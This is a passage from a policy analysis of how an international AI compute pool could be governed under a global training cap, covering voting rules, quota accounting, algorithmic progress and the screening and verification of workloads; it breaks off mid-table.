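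Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, but some still supported it in development banks. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, founded in 2016, has about 100 members and weights votes by contribution. Poor states seem willing to accept a smaller vote when membership brings money they could not otherwise get. They might accept one in a compute pool too, provided members could not vote to take away the access that persuaded these states to join.

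Some organisations soften weighted voting by giving every member the same small number of "basic votes". At the World Bank's main lending arm, these make up about 5% of the total. In the 40-member pool, the same share would raise each small payer's vote from 0.36% to 0.46%, but the top two would still have 57%. The Bank's investment insurance agency goes much further, adjusting votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals.

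Another option is to cap any one member's votes. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, examines nine international funds for health, climate and development to work out how poorer countries could finance AI. It recommends that no single contributor hold more than 20% of the votes. The paper describes its principles as hypotheses that still need testing, so the 20% limit is also only a hypothesis.

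If the 40-member pool capped its two largest payers at 20% of the votes each and divided the remaining votes among the others in proportion to payments, each of the ten middle payers would have 4.5% and the 28 smallest would share 15%. The top two could no longer decide alone, but the ten middle payers and ten of the smallest could together outvote them while paying only about 34% of the budget. A state paying 40% of the budget might well refuse these terms or cut its payment to 20%, since paying more would bring no extra votes.

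The largest payer would probably find a double majority with a threshold of just over half easier to accept. Its full contribution would count, and it would still need other states to pass anything. The Global Environment Facility, one of the funds that Velasco and colleagues studied, requires 60% of contributions and 60% of countries. Under that rule, the largest payer in the 40-member pool would again need just one ally to block a decision.

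However, Velasco and colleagues find that donors influenced the Facility's strategic decisions despite the double majority. They also find that donors have too much power at the vaccine fund Gavi, whose 28-member board divides seats among eight groups. No voting formula can prevent a large contributor from swaying other members by hinting that its next payment will be smaller.

### Different majorities for different subjects

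No single rule suits every decision a pool would make. Large payers mostly need protection against unlimited bills, and small states against losing their access. These are different subjects, so a pool could protect both groups by using different majorities, much as EuroHPC does. One possible division is:

| Subject | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit for the next five years | Two-thirds of states and of contributions | The largest payer can refuse an open-ended bill. |
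| Annual budget within that limit | More than half of states and of contributions | No single payer can block money that members have already promised. |
| Purchases of chips | Votes by contribution, with a 75% majority | The states that bear most of the cost choose the equipment. |
| Each member's minimum access | Two-thirds of all states, including most of the small payers | The members that rely on the minimum can protect it. |
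| Stricter safety rules | More than half of states and of contributions | The pool can respond to new risks fairly easily. |
| Looser safety rules | Two-thirds of states and of contributions | A narrow majority cannot remove a protection. |

EMBL already separates long-term commitments from annual budgets. Its members first agree unanimously on a minimum period of participation and a maximum amount to spend during it, then pass each year's budget by a lower majority. Requiring unanimity would be too risky in a compute pool that included rivals.

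The consequences of a failed vote matter as much as the size of the majority required. If members cannot agree to loosen a safety rule, the existing rule stays in force and little harm follows, but if they cannot agree on a budget, the pool cannot pay its electricity bill and everyone loses access. In the 40-member pool, the top two members could still block an annual budget together, so the agreement should extend the previous year's budget automatically until members pass a new one.

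Safety rules are the hardest to assign. Small states could tighten them only with the support of large payers, which would keep small states from using safety as an excuse to obstruct a rival's research. But under the rule in the table, a state paying 40% could block any loosening, keeping strict limits on the pool while running the same work on its own chips. Requiring members to follow the pool's safety rules in their own facilities would reduce this temptation, though states with large laboratories would probably resist.

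Members would also argue about which subject a decision belonged to. Moving 5,000 chips from training to inference affects access, the budget and perhaps safety, and each side would prefer the subject on which it had more votes. Under Intelsat's permanent agreements, the chair decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, and Forethought reports that the board needed a two-thirds majority to overrule the chair. EuroHPC instead lists which tasks fall under each voting rule. A pool could use such a list and let an independent panel settle the unclear cases.

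However carefully votes were divided, they would cover only the compute the pool was allowed to have. If a separate council led by the United States and China ran the cap, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft envisages, members could control how the pool shared its chips but have little say over how many it could operate.

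## How would the pool count against national quotas and the global cap?

The pool would have to fit inside whatever cap states agreed. Under a stock cap, states would have to decide whose quota the pool's chips counted against, and that decision would determine whether members gained any computing power by joining. Under a training cap, they would need to decide how to count a model that several members had trained. The published drafts contain rules for training caps but no national quotas, so any rule for counting a pool against quotas is still a suggestion.

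### The most detailed draft

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed cap to test a pool against. Besides its limits on new training runs and on clusters, it restricts further training of models that already exist:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
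| Training run above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared sites open to inspectors |

A technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, they might remain the only ones. They would decide by consensus, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. They could also amend the agreement without anyone else's consent, since other parties may only recommend changes. If the agreement promised access to the pool, the two countries could therefore agree to remove that promise.

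The two powers would also have a say in the pool's daily work, because every run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A single inspector could stop the pool from training a medical model even if its members had voted for it unanimously.

The draft would let other states own chips but give them little help in getting them. Sales of AI chips to parties would normally go ahead, but not sales to states outside the agreement. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consent even when the buyer was a party. Scher and colleagues see the right to own chips as a reason to join. States outside the agreement could still remotely rent chips located in member countries, though the commentary raises the possibility of banning this too. Parties would need the owner's agreement to access a model that someone else had trained.

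Pooling does appear in an appendix on how the world might reach such an agreement in stages. One stage includes "pooled resource mechanisms" that would spare countries the cost of independent AI programmes, and a later stage includes shared research infrastructure. Scher and colleagues call these stages a hypothetical scenario, and none of the agreement's fifteen articles creates a pool.

The rules on monitored sites could nevertheless push states towards a pool. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. A university with 64 H100s, for example, could place them in the pool's data centre and still own them. If that data centre was abroad, the technical body would have to approve the move, with at least 14 days' notice.

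The draft would let the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which is its closest equivalent to a stock cap. The limit would leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". It would not divide the chips among countries, so a pool would have to compete for them with the large technology companies.

### Other published limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is much shorter and sets the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulation would begin at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold.

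For a pool, the most important difference is that states would also have to ban possessing and using models above the ceiling. Unlike under the MIRI draft, the pool could not run DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, so members would depend much more on models the pool could train itself.

The treaty would give smaller states more of a voice. All parties would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling, and they would negotiate to create an agency that could adjust it. But the article on sharing the benefits of safe AI only obliges states to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute them. The treaty has no quotas, pool or exemption for an international project.

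The compute count also depends heavily on how the treaty defines FLOP. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which a literal reading would leave out. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. A pool with several types of chip would need a similar rule.

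*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four set a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so a pool's founders should not assume that it will be 10²⁴. Two of these four also limit processing speed, one to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other to 10²⁰, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. If the lower limit applied to each site, a pool of 20,000 H100s would need at least two sites.

### Whose quota should the pool use?

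*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), the published scheme closest to a system of national quotas, proposes giving each company an allowance of FLOP for inference. It rejects equal allowances because they would force companies with hundreds of millions of users to cut service. Applied to states, this reasoning would favour the countries that already use the most AI.

The three rules in the next table are possible designs, not taken from any published draft, and the quotas are invented. The pool has 20,000 chips. One state has a quota of 20,000 chips and uses 5,000 of those in the pool. The host state has a quota of 50,000 chips.

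| Whose quota the pool's chips use | Chips the user state can use in total | Chips left for the host's own use | Effect on the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | 20,000 | 50,000 | None |
| The host's | 25,000 | 30,000 | None |
| A separate international account | 25,000 | 50,000 | Rises by 20,000 unless other quotas shrink |

If pool use counts against the user's quota, a state that uses 5,000 chips in the pool is allowed 5,000 fewer at home. This does not raise the total it may use, but the state might still benefit. It could use a much larger machine than its own for a few weeks, or use quota that it could not afford to fill with its own chips. A state with no quota, however, could not use the pool at all, so this rule would fail the states that most need a guarantee.

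Under this rule, it would suit a pool better if inspectors measured each state's use as an annual average instead of daily, and the world total would stay the same. Suppose four states, each with a quota of 20,000 chips, take turns using 5,000 pool chips, for three months a year each. Each state uses 1,250 pool chips on average, so it could run 18,750 at home. Together they would have 75,000 chips at home and 5,000 in the pool, which equals their combined quota. But if inspectors applied the quota daily, each state would be 3,750 chips over its limit during its turn.

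If the pool counts against the host's quota, the users gain capacity and the host loses 40% of its own. The host would probably demand money or extra computing time as compensation. Few states could give up that much capacity, so the most likely hosts would be the United States and China, which would have the largest quotas. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes a similar problem with companies, which might move abroad to avoid buying allowances. A pool could likewise end up in whichever country had spare quota, even if another had cheaper electricity or a more reliable government.

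If the pool has a separate account, both the user and the host keep their full quotas, but the pool's chips still have to fit under the global cap. Suppose the cap is 20 million chips and national quotas already add up to that number. Adding 20,000 chips for the pool would bring the total to 20.02 million and break the cap.

States would have to set the pool's share aside before dividing the rest. If they reserved 1% of the cap, or 200,000 chips, every national quota would shrink by 1%. The user state's quota would fall to 19,800 chips, and its 5,000 pool chips would bring its total to 24,800. If quotas followed the country shares in Epoch AI's 2026 data, the United States would give up 144,000 chips, China 20,000 and all other states with quotas a combined 36,000.

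A mixture of these rules would probably work best. Each member's guaranteed minimum could come from a separate account, and any extra time a member bought could count against its own quota. Large powers would then know in advance how much capacity they were giving up, and states with no quota would still get some compute.

The MIRI draft requires each party to register the location, type and number of chips in its large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and to update the register every 90 days. The register would show where the chips were but not which state was using them, so the pool would have to keep its own records of use. Each chip-hour should count against exactly one account.

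### Lent chips and donated quotas

Members might lend chips to the pool without physically moving them. Suppose a state has 20,000 chips, its full quota, and lends 2,000. If the loaned chips were counted in the pool's account instead of the state's, the state could buy 2,000 more. If it did, the world would have 2,000 extra chips, which would be lawful only if the pool's account had room for them. When the loan ended, the state would have 22,000 chips, 2,000 over its quota.

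Lent chips should therefore stay on the lender's quota unless the pool's account has room. A lender that has replaced its lent chips should also have to free up part of its quota before taking them back.

Donating idle quota is different because the state gives up the right to operate chips it doesn't have. A state with a quota of 16,000 chips but only 1,000 in hand might donate 10,000 of its quota to the pool. Richer members could then buy those 10,000 chips, for about $330 million at Colossus's cost per chip. If the donor could use 3,000 of them, it would have four times as much computing as before without paying for any hardware.

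This is a fairly attractive deal for a poor state, but it would mean 10,000 more chips running worldwide, even though the cap would formally still be met. Governments that wanted the cap for safety reasons might have expected many quotas to go unused. They could allow for the extra computing by setting a lower cap at the start.

A donation of quota should last about as long as the chips, roughly four years. If the donor could take its quota back after one year, the pool would have to switch off nearly new machines.

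### One model trained by many states

A training cap must apply to each model, because states could easily get around a cap on each state by pooling their compute. If every state could contribute up to 10²⁴ FLOP to a shared model, 30 states could train one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 30 times the MIRI draft's limit and about seven times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. Each state would have stayed within its allowance while helping to train a model the cap was meant to prevent.

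Counting by state would also be too strict in other cases. A state that trained a hundred separate models with 10²⁴ FLOP each would use 10²⁶ FLOP in total, even though none of the models would break the cap.

Scher and colleagues apply their limit to each training run. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for limits on the compute used to train "any given AI model". The two wordings have the same effect when the pool trains a model once, from start to finish, but not when several members work on it in turn.

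Suppose the pool trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Ten members then fine-tune it one after another, each starting from the previous member's version and using 9 × 10²² FLOP. Every step is below the MIRI draft's limit for its type of training, but the final model has received 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. If each member fine-tuned its own copy of the original, each copy would have received 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and all ten would be within the cap.

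A run split between the pool and a member's own machines raises a similar problem. A ministry could do 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training in the pool and the same amount at home, and each half would look like a permitted run at its own site. Even a cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40% of theoretical speed, would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, enough to take a model already trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP over the cap.

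The next table separates the rules in the MIRI draft from suggested additions that could close these gaps. The additions are not part of any published treaty.

| Case | Published rule in the MIRI draft | Suggested addition |
|---|---|---|
| Several states train one model together | The limit applies to the whole run | Give states no training allowances that they could combine |
| Members fine-tune a model in turn | Each later run has a limit of 10²³ FLOP | Keep a running total for each model, including the training of every earlier version it builds on |
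| Members merge separately trained copies | None specific to merging | Add up all the fine-tuning, but count the shared original only once |
| A run moves between the pool and home machines | Parties must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance | Make users declare all training elsewhere, before and after their time in the pool |
| Members fine-tune a model that was above the cap before it took effect | Each later run has a limit of 10²³ FLOP | Apply that limit to the total of all later training |

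A running total would not work once the pool had published a model's parameters, because anyone could continue the training. The pool could leave a margin by stopping the training of its open-weight models at, say, 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so that a user could add another 2 × 10²³ FLOP without exceeding the cap.

The running total would also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The small model inherits none of the teacher's parameters, so its running total would start at zero. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that methods of counting FLOP still contain ambiguities. A pool would run into these ambiguities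 sooner than most laboratories because so many groups would share its models.

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

As algorithms and data improve, a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP one year from now would match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, and one three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would match DeepSeek-R1 if it used methods developed about 15 months after R1's.

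The true rate is very uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates roughly threefold, based on the falling price of running open models, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds rates of 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on the method, and projects about 20-fold for the following year.

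The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how long it would take before a 10²⁴ FLOP run could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run that uses today's methods.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to make up a hundredfold difference |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The higher estimates rest on weak data. Epoch AI points out that companies often do not publish their training compute and benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough to show a trend. But MIRI's estimate measures how quickly developers can catch up with existing models, which is what a pool under a low cap would be doing.

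Algorithmic progress might slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many past gains came from methods that help more as training runs grow. Using its results, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency improved about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as runs grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from switching to the Transformer, the design that language models now use.

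Forethought concludes that a firm cap would last longer than the threefold figure implies. This is plausible, but the underlying experiments were small, and the results for large runs are extrapolations. Researchers may also have favoured methods that suit large runs because runs were growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit could lead them to make better use of small runs instead.

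A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that limiting developers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the past innovations it examined.

States might respond by lowering the cap every year, as Miotti expects. This would affect what a pool should promise. If the cap fell threefold a year from 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest permitted run would need about 78,000 chip-hours after two years, down from 700,000. A promise of one maximum-size run a year would then provide about 78,000 chip-hours, while a promise of 700,000 chip-hours would cover about nine such runs.

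Members would also need the pool less for training, so inference would make up an even larger share of its work. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, then after three years an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about 68 days instead of five years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute limits would eventually become unworkable if this continued.

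A stock cap would also loosen. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for inference to a third each year, then two years from now 20,000 chips could do the work that 180,000 do today, at the same quality. A pool with a fixed number of chips could serve many more people, provided they did not all want larger models.

To prevent this loosening, the MIRI draft would restrict research into more efficient training methods and chips. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Parties could not fund or host banned research, so members might be in breach if the pool's researchers carried it out. These restrictions would be hard on states with few chips, which have the most to gain from methods that need less computing. Forethought's argument that there is less need to ban the research if a cap on training lasts longer than expected is therefore important to them.

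## Which workloads would be allowed, and how would they be checked?

A limit on FLOP controls how large a model can get, but a model's size doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. A pool would therefore need rules about what members may do with the chips, and a way to check that members comply. Most published ideas for such checks concern commercial cloud companies or treaties between rivals, so a pool would have to adapt them.

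### One application, from request to release

Suppose a research institute in Zambia asks for about 3,500 chip-hours to train a model that predicts how proteins behave. The institute wants to use the model to design a malaria vaccine, but someone else might use it to design a toxin. The run would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft. The institute and the procedure are invented, though several steps have precedents.

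The pool would first check who was applying. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such checks for American cloud companies, based on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. A provider would record a customer's legal name, address, directors and tax number, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or substantially controlled it. The provider would then compare these details with government registries. The checks should be quick for a public institute and slower for a start-up with investors in several countries.

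Banking history suggests that the checks would need enforcement. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. If each member state vetted its own researchers, the pool would need an outside auditor who could penalise careless vetting.

The institute would also state the purpose of the job, the source of its data and who would receive the model. Egan and Heim concede that providers can collect such statements but may struggle to verify them. The pool could then assign the job to a risk class:

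| Risk class | Which jobs | Who approves them | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 10²² FLOP, on a harmless subject | Pool staff | None |
| Large | Above 10²² FLOP | A screening panel | A declaration of all earlier training, and closer monitoring |
| Sensitive | Any size, if the subject could help someone build weapons or attack computers | The panel, with specialists in the subject | Separate machines, and tests before release |

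A procedure based only on size could miss the protein model, which is small but sensitive. On Europe's shared supercomputers, companies that want up to 50,000 GPU hours can get approval within four working days, according to LUMI, while larger applications wait for a cut-off date. A pool could copy this fast route, but it should first exclude sensitive jobs from it.

The panel would then judge the proposal. Under EuroHPC JU's (2024) call for AI projects, staff check the paperwork, the computing centre checks that the job is feasible, and two independent experts score the proposal. The experts give up to five points for each of three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the work plan. A proposal needs at least three points on each and ten in total. None of these criteria measures danger, so a protein model with possible weapons use could get full marks. A pool would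 need a separate safety decision that good scores elsewhere could not outweigh.

If the panel approved the job, the operator would monitor the run. The finished model would stay on the pool's machines while specialists tested it. They might then let the institute publish the model, give it only to the institute, let approved researchers use it remotely, or withhold it. This review has to come before release because nobody can recall a published model. A final report like the one EuroHPC JU requires within three months of a project's end could arrive after the team had already put its model online.

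### What hardware records reveal

An operator can learn a fair amount about a workload without reading the user's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines the records that computing companies keep for billing and maintenance.

| Record | Examples | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing the job could have used |
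| The whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Which machines worked together, and probably whether they were training a model or running one |
| Individual machines | How busy the chips and their memory were | A closer estimate of the FLOP used |
| The job itself | Code, data and settings | What the user trained on, the design of the model, and whether the user ran a required test |

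Companies already collect the first two types of record, and some collect the third. They normally cannot inspect the fourth.

Billing records give only an upper limit on the computation performed. If the institute used 64 H100s for 55 hours, the chips could have performed up to 1.25 × 10²² FLOP at full theoretical speed, which is above the monitoring threshold. If records from the individual machines showed that the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the estimate would fall to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

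Training and inference also use power differently. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, while inference power use varies unpredictably (*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, 2026). Software can learn to recognise such differences. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe to record the electrical activity of chips in 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their method separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. An inspector could take such measurements without relying on software that the operator controls.

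These results are encouraging, but even a small error rate would cause many false alarms. Suppose a pool ran 2,000 jobs a year, ten of which did not match their declarations. A classifier that was right 95% of the time would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 100 honest jobs. At 97% accuracy, it would still flag about 60. The pool should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to question the user, not to stop the job automatically.

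Accuracy would probably be lower in practice. Heim and colleagues note that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. Classification also becomes harder when users try to mislead the operator, and they will have more incentive to do so as models become more valuable.

### What requires the code or data

Hardware records can't show whether the Zambian institute trained its model on the proteins it listed. Heim and colleagues conclude that checking this currently requires direct access to the user's code or data, which they consider unacceptable for a commercial provider. A pool could require this access in exchange for free computing time. A university might agree, but a drug company or a hospital with patient records probably would not, especially if the pool's staff came from rival states.

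Confidential computing might help by using security features in some recent chips to hide data from the machine's operator while letting the user prove particular facts about a job. For example, the institute could keep the model secret and still prove that it had run a safety test. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated these methods for checking AI workloads in normal operation.

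*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how rival states could check each other's workloads. While a job ran, the chips or the network equipment would produce a short code that matched the exact data and program. The user would later send the data and program to a neutral data centre that both sides had jointly built and guarded. Computers there would check them against the code, test whether the job had followed the rules, and release only the result of these checks. A pool would be a natural site for such a centre, since its members would already share a facility.

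Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because shared institutions usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources. This is a little too optimistic for a compute pool, because members could confirm that the chips existed and that each state got its allotted computing time, but would still have trouble checking what a confidential job did.

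Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks that could each work independently:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Determined states will probably be able to get around the first three verification methods until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. The last three, which rely on staff, need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear. A new pool would therefore depend heavily on its staff, and should protect whistleblowers from the day it opens.

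A pool's operator would have a clear advantage over a treaty inspector because it would know where all of its chips were and could account for every hour. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of chips and finding undeclared ones, including uses in hidden data centres. The pool's own screening would not have to find hidden chips elsewhere, though they would remain a serious problem for the cap.

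### How public supercomputers handle military use

Operators of existing supercomputers rely mostly on applicants' promises. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) requires EuroHPC's machines to "focus on civilian applications". EuroHPC's 2024 call for AI projects also required applicants to promise not to use their results for military purposes. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, must similarly confirm that their proposal focuses exclusively on civil uses, according to *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024).

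Research funders recognise that technology developed for a civil purpose can still cause harm. Eureka (2026), an international research network, covers dual use, civil focus and misuse of results under separate headings in its ethics guidance. Dual-use items have both civil and military applications, and exporting them may require a licence. The Zambian institute could honestly declare a civil purpose and still produce a dual-use model that someone else later misused.

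CEA, the French atomic energy commission, reserves the right to ban any user of its public computing centre who breaks its rules. The threat of a ban deters scientists who need the machine every year, but it would do little to deter a state that needed only one training run.

EuroHPC's civilian rule also has a large exception. At the Union's request, the executive director must grant direct access in cases that the Union considers essential for its security and defence. An alliance can accept such a clause because its members broadly agree on who their enemies are. In a pool that included rivals, a defence project that one member considered essential could give another a strong reason to leave. The pool would be safer with a complete ban on military work, even if some members doubted that others were complying.

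### Three kinds of rule and four jobs

A pool could limit the size of jobs, ban certain purposes, or allow only listed techniques, as the MIRI draft does. Size limits are popular partly because the alternatives are difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a stand-in for danger because researchers do not understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on direct judgements of risk.

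The table applies each rule on its own to four jobs of invented sizes, under a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Job | List of permitted techniques | List of banned purposes | Size limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop-disease model, 10²⁰ FLOP | Allowed if the method is standard | Allowed | Allowed |
| National-language model, 8 × 10²³ FLOP | Allowed, unless it needs a new method | Allowed, though the state might later use it for surveillance | Allowed after close checks |
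| Protein model, 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Allowed, because the method is ordinary | Depends on what the applicant declares | Allowed with little review |
| Safety research on a dangerous model, 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Refused if the method is new | Refused if the ban covers making dangerous models | Allowed with little review |

The crop-disease model would be easy to approve under any of these rules. It needs about 70 chip-hours, and a long review would cost more than the computing.

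The size limit works badly for the other three. The language model would get the closest attention because it uses 160 times as much compute as the protein model, although it is probably much less dangerous. Egan and Heim acknowledge this weakness in their own scheme, which would apply only to very large customers. They note that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, but leave these to other safeguards. A pool could not leave smaller models to other safeguards, because most of its members' projects would be small.

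A list of permitted techniques would not catch the protein model either, because developers can use the same method for vaccines and toxins. It could also delay the language model, because a country with little text online may need a new way to train on scarce data and would have to wait for approval before trying it. Checking compliance with the list would require access to the code as well.

Banning certain purposes comes closest to what members care about, but the rule depends on users declaring their purposes honestly. It is still useful, because a false declaration would give the pool clear grounds to punish the user. The rule would need careful wording, because safety researchers may deliberately train a model to deceive people so that they can test ways of detecting deception. A ban on creating dangerous models would stop this work in the pool and leave it to companies with their own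 chips.

The best approach is probably for a job's size to determine how closely the operator monitors it and for its subject to determine who reviews it. The safety project could go ahead on isolated machines with a short list of named staff, who would delete the model afterwards. The panel would also have to ask whether researchers could answer the same question with a weaker model.

### Who sits on the panel?

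At EuroHPC JU, a committee of scientists and engineers from several countries ranks proposals for one of the access schemes. A similar committee could judge whether a protein model was dangerous, but governments would want some say in who sat on it. The pool's members could elect the committee's specialists for fixed terms by a double majority, and no specialist should judge an application from their own country.

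The panel's voting rule matters as much as its membership. If the panel had to approve sensitive jobs unanimously, one hostile government could block a rival's vaccine research through a friendly panellist. Requiring a two-thirds majority would prevent this, though inspectors under the MIRI draft could still stop the larger runs.

States that pay for a facility usually want to control outsiders' access. Under the Council of the European Union's rules for Europe's planned gigafactories, a body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site must approve any access agreement with a foreign organisation that might raise concerns about the Union's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". The EU can reasonably set such terms for its own machines, but in an international pool the word "interests" alone could justify refusing almost anyone, including a company that competed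 with a firm in a large member state.

The customer checks could cause similar trouble. Egan and Heim wrote their scheme for the US government, partly to enforce export controls on China. Its possible warning signs include a customer having directors with ties to a "country of concern" or internet addresses there. Another is a customer's presence in a country on an international list of high-risk places for money laundering. In August 2023 that list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A pool that copied these criteria would treat every Iranian application as suspicious, even one for a crop-disease model. SESAME, which has both Iran and Israel as members, could hardly operate under them.

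### How could a refused state appeal?

Safety would be an easy pretext for exclusion because the evidence is often secret and few governments could judge it. Several rules would make abuse harder:

- The founding agreement lists the permitted grounds for refusal, and national origin is not one of them.
- The panel gives written reasons and explains what change to the project would make it acceptable.
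- Specialists review the proposal without seeing which country it comes from, while other staff check the applicant's identity.
- The pool publishes refusal rates for each member and risk class.

Refusal rates would reveal patterns that could be missed in single cases. If the panel refused 40% of sensitive applications from one group of states and 5% from another, it would have to explain the difference. There might be an innocent explanation, such as some countries proposing riskier work.

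EuroHPC's appeal procedure would be too weak for a pool. Applicants can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise a decision but not overturn it. The EU's Court of Justice can hear disputes over EuroHPC contracts that contain an arbitration clause. A state that had accepted a cap in return for computing time, and was then refused that time, would want a binding decision from people who had not taken part in the refusal, such as three arbitrators from a list that all members had approved.

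If an appeal lasted four months, the state could lose its block of chips for a whole quarter even if it won. The pool should add the lost hours to a later quarter or let the state use the chips for another project during the appeal.

Objections based on secret intelligence are the hardest to handle. One member might accuse the Zambian institute of working for a weapons programme but refuse to show its evidence to a panel that included rivals. A possible compromise is to let any member delay a sensitive job for 30 days without giving proof, after which the objection would lapse unless the member showed its evidence to the arbitrators. An annual limit on the number of delays would keep members from using them routinely.

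### Keeping data from other members

Screening would give the pool's staff valuable information. Applications would reveal what each country's scientists were working on, and even the hardware records might show a sudden rise in a health ministry's computing use. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. Their suggested safeguards include requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

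EuroHPC's law requires the organisations that run its machines to protect personal data and trade secrets, but EuroHPC may publish a project's final report, including the team's names, a year after the computing time ends. A pool could publish such reports for standard jobs and withhold the details of sensitive ones. It should also limit what each staff member can see, so that those who read proposals cannot see the hardware records, and log each time someone opens a file.

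New tools could eventually reduce the need to trust the staff. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that they could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Until the tools are reliable, some members will probably keep their most sensitive data at home and use the pool for other work.

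## Should states be guaranteed raw compute or access to models?

Screening is hard largely because a pool promises its members chip time, which they can use for almost anything. It could promise finished models instead, which many states would find more useful. But a state that receives only finished models depends on whoever trains them.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines "benefit sharing" as efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. It distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the profits. A compute pool could offer either of the first two.

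### Four possible promises

A pool could promise a state:

- **Chip time.** The state receives a number of chip-hours and decides what to run, within the pool's rules.
- **Remote access.** The state's users send requests to the most capable model the cap allows, which stays on its owner's machines.
- **A licensed copy.** The state receives the model's parameters, runs them at home and agrees not to pass them on.
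- **An open-weight model with compute.** Anyone can download the model, and the pool supplies the chips to run it.

| | Chip time | Remote access | Licensed copy | Open-weight model with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
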